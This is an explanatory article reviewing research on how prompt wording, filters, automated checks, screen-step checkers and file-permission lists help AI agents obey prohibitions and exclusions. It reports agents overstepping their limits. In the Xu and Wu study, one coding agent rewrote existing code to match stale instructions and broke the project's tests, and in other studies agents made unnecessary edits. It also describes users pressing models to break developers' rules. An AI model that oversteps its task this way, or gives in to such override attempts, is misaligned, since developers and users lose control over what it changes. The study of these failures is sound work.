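Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, a guide to the current Claude models, recommends telling the model what to do instead of what not to do. For example, it replaces "Do not use markdown in your response" with a request for flowing paragraphs. But a sample prompt in the same guide contains "DO NOT use ordered lists" and "NEVER output a series of overly short bullet points", so Anthropic evidently still finds prohibitions useful.

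*A Tutorial on Prompt Engineering* (2026) explains the reason for such advice. "Do not make the answer verbose" names a fault without specifying a length, while a request for three bullets of under twenty words each gives the model a clear target. The tutorial reserves prohibitions for hard limits, such as never running destructive commands without confirmation. Both sources offer this as advice rather than as a test result. Prohibitions are common in practice, and *Prompts in the Wild* (2026) found at least one negative instruction in about 31% of the prompts it collected from software.

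In *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?*, Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues (2026) compared wordings directly. They took 86 programming tasks from ten projects and added one rule to each project's instruction file, which the agent reads at the start of every session. The rule required the comment `# @tracked` below the first line of every Python function the agent added or changed. A session counted as compliant only if every such function had the comment.

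| Model | "Add the comment..." | The same, with a reason | "If you add or modify a function..." | "Never add or modify a function without..." |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 78.0% | 77.2% | 64.2% | 70.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 71.6% | 49.4% | 35.6% | 17.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 6.7% | 20.4% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 1.3% | 0.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

The direct instruction worked much better than the prohibition for Sonnet, but the smaller gap for Opus could be due to chance. The prohibition was also awkwardly worded, using two negative words, "never" and "without", to express a requirement. A plain ban such as "don't delete the archive" may cause fewer problems.

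The version with "if" lowered compliance for the first three models, although its condition added nothing to the rule. This suggests leaving unnecessary conditions out of requests. Anthropic's guide also recommends explaining the reason for an instruction, but in this test giving a reason helped gpt-oss-120b, hurt Sonnet and made no difference to Opus. Tsuchida and colleagues tested only one sentence of each kind, so some of these effects may be specific to those sentences.

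### Is negation itself the problem?

Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, suggest that negation is only part of the problem. They asked models to answer 100 short questions in an exact number of words and varied only the wording of that rule. These are the averages for 11 models, with eight words as the example:

| Wording | Answers of the right length |
|---|---|
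| "Do not fail to answer using exactly eight words." | 50.1% |
| "Answer using exactly eight words." | 49.5% |
| "Avoid giving an answer that is not exactly eight words." | 46.9% |
| "Do not use more or fewer than eight words." | 39.0% |
| "Avoid using any number of words other than eight." | 28.9% |

The double negative in the first row did no harm, and a positive wording can fail almost as badly as a negative one. In a second comparison with nine of the models, the direct instruction scored 54.9% and the last wording in the table scored 33.8%. A positive sentence that put the number at the end, "The total number of words in your answer should be exactly eight", scored only 36.7%.

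The three best wordings in the table all contain the phrase "exactly eight words". Models may respond mainly to that phrase rather than to the negation around it, though Zhan and colleagues did not test this explanation. They capped answers at 120 tokens and switched off GPT-5.5's reasoning, so the differences may shrink when models can reason first.

Warning a model about negation seems to help only a little on average. In *This is not a Disimprovement*, Barreto and Jana (2025) tried prompts that warned the model or gave it a persona. These raised overall accuracy by at most 3.17 percentage points, though the largest gain in a single category, which they call distractor negation, was 25.14 points.

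The physics experiment described earlier supports naming the replacement when a request involves a substitution. Tang suggests going further and turning "do not use Y, use Z instead" into explicit steps for using Z, but did not test this. An open exclusion such as "any city but Madrid" is harder to rewrite because it has no short positive equivalent. A model that rewrites it in positive terms may drop the exclusion, as the small model did when it rewrote instructions for robots.

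### How strict should a rule sound?

Some models follow a rule only if it is worded as a command. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) compared verbs such as "must", "should" and "recommend". GPT-OSS, Qwen 3.5 and Llama 4 almost always complied, whichever verb the rule used, but Grok and DeepSeek complied far less often when the wording was weaker than a command.

*IH-BENCHMARK* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested three increasingly strict ways of wording a rule on 32 model configurations. A developer's standing instructions contained the rule, such as a ban on a certain word, and a user then asked the model to break it. The first wording only stated the rule. The second added clauses that closed loopholes and told the model to ignore attempts to override it. The third also prescribed the exact refusal the model had to give.

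| Model | Plain rule | Rule with added clauses | Rule with a prescribed refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 32 | 78.3% | 93.2% | 85.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 85.2% | 93.3% | 100.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 70.1% | 88.6% | 41.1% |
| Qwen3 235B | 33.1% | 70.6% | 82.0% |

A model failed the third version if it obeyed the rule but refused in different words, so the drop in the last column does not show that models broke the rule more often. The gain from the second version is clearer, but it comes from a situation in which someone is trying to defeat the rule. Stricter wording would probably help less with a customer's request for no onions, which nobody is trying to defeat.

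Models also obeyed narrow bans more often than broad ones. They obeyed a ban on one tool in 89.5% of cases, a ban on all tools with some exceptions in 70.4%, and a ban on every tool in 53.2%. Broad bans leave fewer ways to do what the user asked, which may explain the difference. Anthropic warns that forceful phrases like "CRITICAL: You MUST use this tool" may make Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 use a tool too often.

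When two sources conflict, it can help more to state which one takes precedence. In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) built 40 Python projects whose instruction files asked for conventions that the existing code no longer used. Claude Code (running Claude Sonnet 5.5) and Codex CLI (running GPT-6 Sol) followed the code in 4.2% of their choices. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of its 80 runs but still mostly followed the file. Codex CLI rewrote existing code to match the file in 20 of its 80 runs, and the project's tests then failed in 17 of those 20.

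The researchers then added one sentence to the user's instructions, telling the agents to follow the existing code when it disagreed with the documentation and to report each inconsistency. The share of choices that followed the code rose to 91.4%, and neither agent rewrote existing code. An equivalent sentence for a food order would be "If this order conflicts with my saved preferences, follow the order", though nobody appears to have tested it.

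### Exact filters

Wording, reminders and records like StateForge's can only influence the model's choice. An exact filter removes excluded items before the model can choose them. It is also stricter than E-SENS, which only lowers an excluded document's score.

Huang, Beygi and colleagues (2026), in *MACS*, used filters in a shopping assistant for laptops. A language model converts a request such as "under $1,000, no HP" into fields, and ordinary software turns the fields into a database condition:

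`price <= 1000 AND brand NOT ILIKE '%HP%'`

The second half keeps only products whose brand field does not contain "HP". The software then searches the titles of the results for the excluded brand, because some catalogue entries have a condition such as "New" or "Recertified" in the brand field. An HP laptop with "Recertified" as its brand would pass the brand filter, but the title search would catch it if "HP" was in the title.

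The full system returned only products that respected the user's brand exclusions. When the researchers removed the conditions from the database query, the share of products that did so fell to 68.4% on 19 queries with brand restrictions. They wrote the queries themselves and checked the results with similar database conditions, so a mislabelled laptop could have passed both the filter and the test. The filter is fast. The database search takes about 0.4 seconds, while the language model takes 1.9 seconds to extract the fields.

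If fewer than three products remain after filtering, the system drops the least important optional specifications and tells the user which ones. It never drops a brand exclusion or a price limit on its own. If the user later says "actually HP is fine", it removes the exclusion for HP.

A filter cannot act on information that the database lacks, such as whether a laptop's fan is annoying. It also works only if the language model extracts the right brand. The condition above would not exclude a product listed under "Hewlett-Packard", because that name does not contain the string "HP".

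### Turning written rules into checks

Software projects have many kinds of rules, so they need more than one database filter. *CONTEXTCOV* (Sharma, 2026) uses language models to translate a project's written rules into small programs. Some of these inspect a command before it runs. If the rules forbid `npm run compile`, for example, the program blocks the command and shows the agent the rule it broke. Others search the agent's code for forbidden patterns or check which parts of the project depend on each other. For rules that are too vague for a program to check, such as a principle of good design, a language model issues a warning.

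Sharma produced 788 checks for 12 projects and ran them on the existing code. Human reviewers judged 82.81% of a sample of 384 reported violations to be correct, so about one report in six was a false alarm. This figure does not measure how many real violations the checks missed.

When GPT-5.2 received feedback from the checks on 300 programming tasks, the share of its final results that passed every check rose from 67.0% to 88.3%, and the share of tasks it solved rose from 53.0% to 57.3%. Average time per task increased from 328 to 422 seconds. The same checks supplied the feedback and scored the results, so the agent may sometimes have earned credit for satisfying a mistaken check.

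Feedback from a second language model appeared to lower compliance to 50.3%, but that comparison is doubtful because the study may have reported the reviewing model's own verdicts instead of the programs' results. Those verdicts gave the same pass rate and average number of violations as the reported figures.

The translation can also make a rule broader than its author intended. ContextCov turns "Use pnpm", which names one tool for installing software packages, into a ban on three alternatives throughout the project. If the developer meant the rule for a single folder, the check will block legitimate commands elsewhere. Sharma prefers such false alarms to missed violations, and developers can edit the checks before using them.

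### Checking each step on a screen

When an agent operates an app by tapping the screen, there may be no command or database query to intercept. Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *GUI-PRA*, had a second model check each step before the agent took it:

1. The agent proposes eight possible actions.
2. The checking model selects relevant principles from a collection, such as submitting a form only after filling in the required fields, and turns them into criteria for the current screen.
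3. It inspects the screenshot, zooming in or locating buttons where necessary.
4. It scores the proposals, and the agent carries out the best one.

In one example, the user asked the agent to fill in a new contact and added "Do NOT hit save." A checker that measures only visible progress could mark the unsaved form as unfinished. GUI-PRA included the prohibition in its criteria and directed the agent to stop once the fields were filled in. This is a single case, and Xiong and colleagues report no success rate for prohibitions.

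Across all the tasks in AndroidWorld, a set of tests in phone apps, the method raised the success rate of Qwen3-VL 8B from 47.60% to 54.74%. A simpler checker without criteria or visual tools reached 49.57%. The full process took about 18 seconds per step, including 6.7 seconds for inspecting the screen. When the acting agent had to use the principles and visual tools itself, instead of leaving them to a separate checker, its success rate fell to 32.76%.

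The checker can choose only among the actions the agent proposes. If the user has forbidden saving and all eight proposals involve pressing "save", it has no good option. It can also misread the screen. In one task it repeatedly mistook the Google Lens shortcut for the camera, and a similar mistake about a save button could lead it to choose a forbidden action.

### Limits on which files an agent may edit

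In *Toward Bounding Coding-Agent Autonomy in Software Maintenance*, Eun, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave a coding agent a list of file permissions for each task. Another agent prepared the list, which showed which files the coding agent could edit, could only read, had to change and had to leave alone.

| Result over 40 tasks | Without the list | With the list |
|---|---|---|
| Unnecessary edits | 56 | 22 |
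| Missing edits | 62 | 34 |
| Fully acceptable results | 9 | 18 |

The list also helped the agent find the right files, which may explain part of the improvement. Unnecessary edits still fell from 29 to 9 in the 21 tasks where the agent changed at least one of the same files with and without the list. The agent attempted each task only once with the list and once without it, and all the tasks came from one company's software.

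These limits were only advice, so the agent could still edit a protected file. File permissions would prevent that, but they would also block necessary changes if the list of editable files was too narrow, which was the cause of some failures in the study. Limits on whole files also don't protect anything inside an editable file, including the descriptions that coding agents often rewrote in the tests discussed above.

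### A filter, a preview and a final comparison

An agent can also read the request back to the user or show them the planned changes before acting. Afterward, it can compare the final state with the request. No published study appears to measure how often any of these methods stops an agent from breaking an exclusion. Researchers do score agents by comparing final states, but in those tests they already know the correct result.

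A read-back is most useful when software produces it from the tool call. If the language model summarises the conversation instead, the summary may match the user's request even though the agent placed the wrong order, as in the earlier takeaway example.

Suppose a user tells an email agent, "Archive everything except mail from my bank." The bank is Northbank, and the agent turns the exception into a filter that keeps any message whose sender's address contains `northbank.example`.

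| Message | Sender | Correct action | First filter | Corrected filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly statement | `info@northbank.example` | Keep | Keep | Keep |
| Card payment alert | `alerts@northbank-cards.example` | Keep | **Archive** (wrong) | Keep |
| Fake security warning | `help@northbank.example.verify.example` | Archive | **Keep** (wrong) | Archive |
| Shop newsletter | `news@shop.example` | Archive | Archive | Archive |

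The first filter follows its rule exactly but still gets two of the four messages wrong. It misses the address the bank uses for card alerts and accepts a fraudulent address that contains the bank's name. The logic solver described earlier has the same limitation.

A preview would list the card alert among the messages to archive, and the user could point out the mistake before anything changed. The corrected filter accepts only senders whose address ends in exactly `@northbank.example` or `@northbank-cards.example`. However, few users would read through a list of thousands of messages. The preview would be more useful if it put doubtful cases first, such as messages that mention the bank but are due for archiving.

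Once the user approves the preview, the software can save the list of messages to keep. If I is the set of messages in the inbox before the change, K the approved set to keep and A the old archive, the result should be:

- inbox = K
- archive = A ∪ (I \ K)

The comparison excludes messages that arrive in the meantime. It would reveal whether the agent had stopped after the first page of results, archived the bank statement, or deleted messages instead of archiving them. Finding the error afterwards is still useful here because the user can unarchive messages, but it would be too late for a payment or a sent email.

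The comparison works because K comes from a list the user has checked. If the software calculated K with the first filter and nobody looked at the preview, the comparison would show no error when the agent archived the card alert.

### What each method costs and gains

The gains below measure different things, so their sizes do not show which method is best.

| Method | Error addressed | Measured gain | Cost | Setting |
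|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct instruction instead of "never... without" | Overlooked rule | Compliance from 17.3% to 71.6% for Sonnet 5; no clear gain for Opus 5 | Almost none | One coding rule (Tsuchida and colleagues) |
| Clauses that reject attempts to override a rule | Giving in to a conflicting request | Compliance from 78.3% to 93.2% | Longer prompt | Developers' rules against users' requests (McCauley and colleagues) |
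| Sentence stating which source takes precedence | Following outdated instructions | Choices matching the code from 4.2% to 91.4% | One sentence | 40 Python projects (Xu and Wu) |
| Exact filter | Excluded items among the results | Suitable products from 68.4% to 100% | Reliable database fields | 19 laptop searches (Huang and colleagues) |
| Written rules turned into programs | Broken project rules | Results passing all checks from 67.0% to 88.3% | About 94 seconds per task; false alarms | 300 programming tasks (Sharma) |
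| Step-by-step screen check | Wrong action in an app | Tasks completed from 47.6% to 54.7%; no figure for prohibitions | About 18 seconds per step in total | Phone apps (Xiong and colleagues) |
| List of files the agent may edit | Unnecessary changes | Unnecessary edits from 56 to 22 | A new list for each task | 40 tasks at one company (Eun and colleagues) |
| Read-back or preview | Misunderstood request | No measurement found | User's time and attention | Email example only |
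| Final-state comparison | Wrong or incomplete changes | No measurement found | A record of the earlier state and a correct rule | Email example only |
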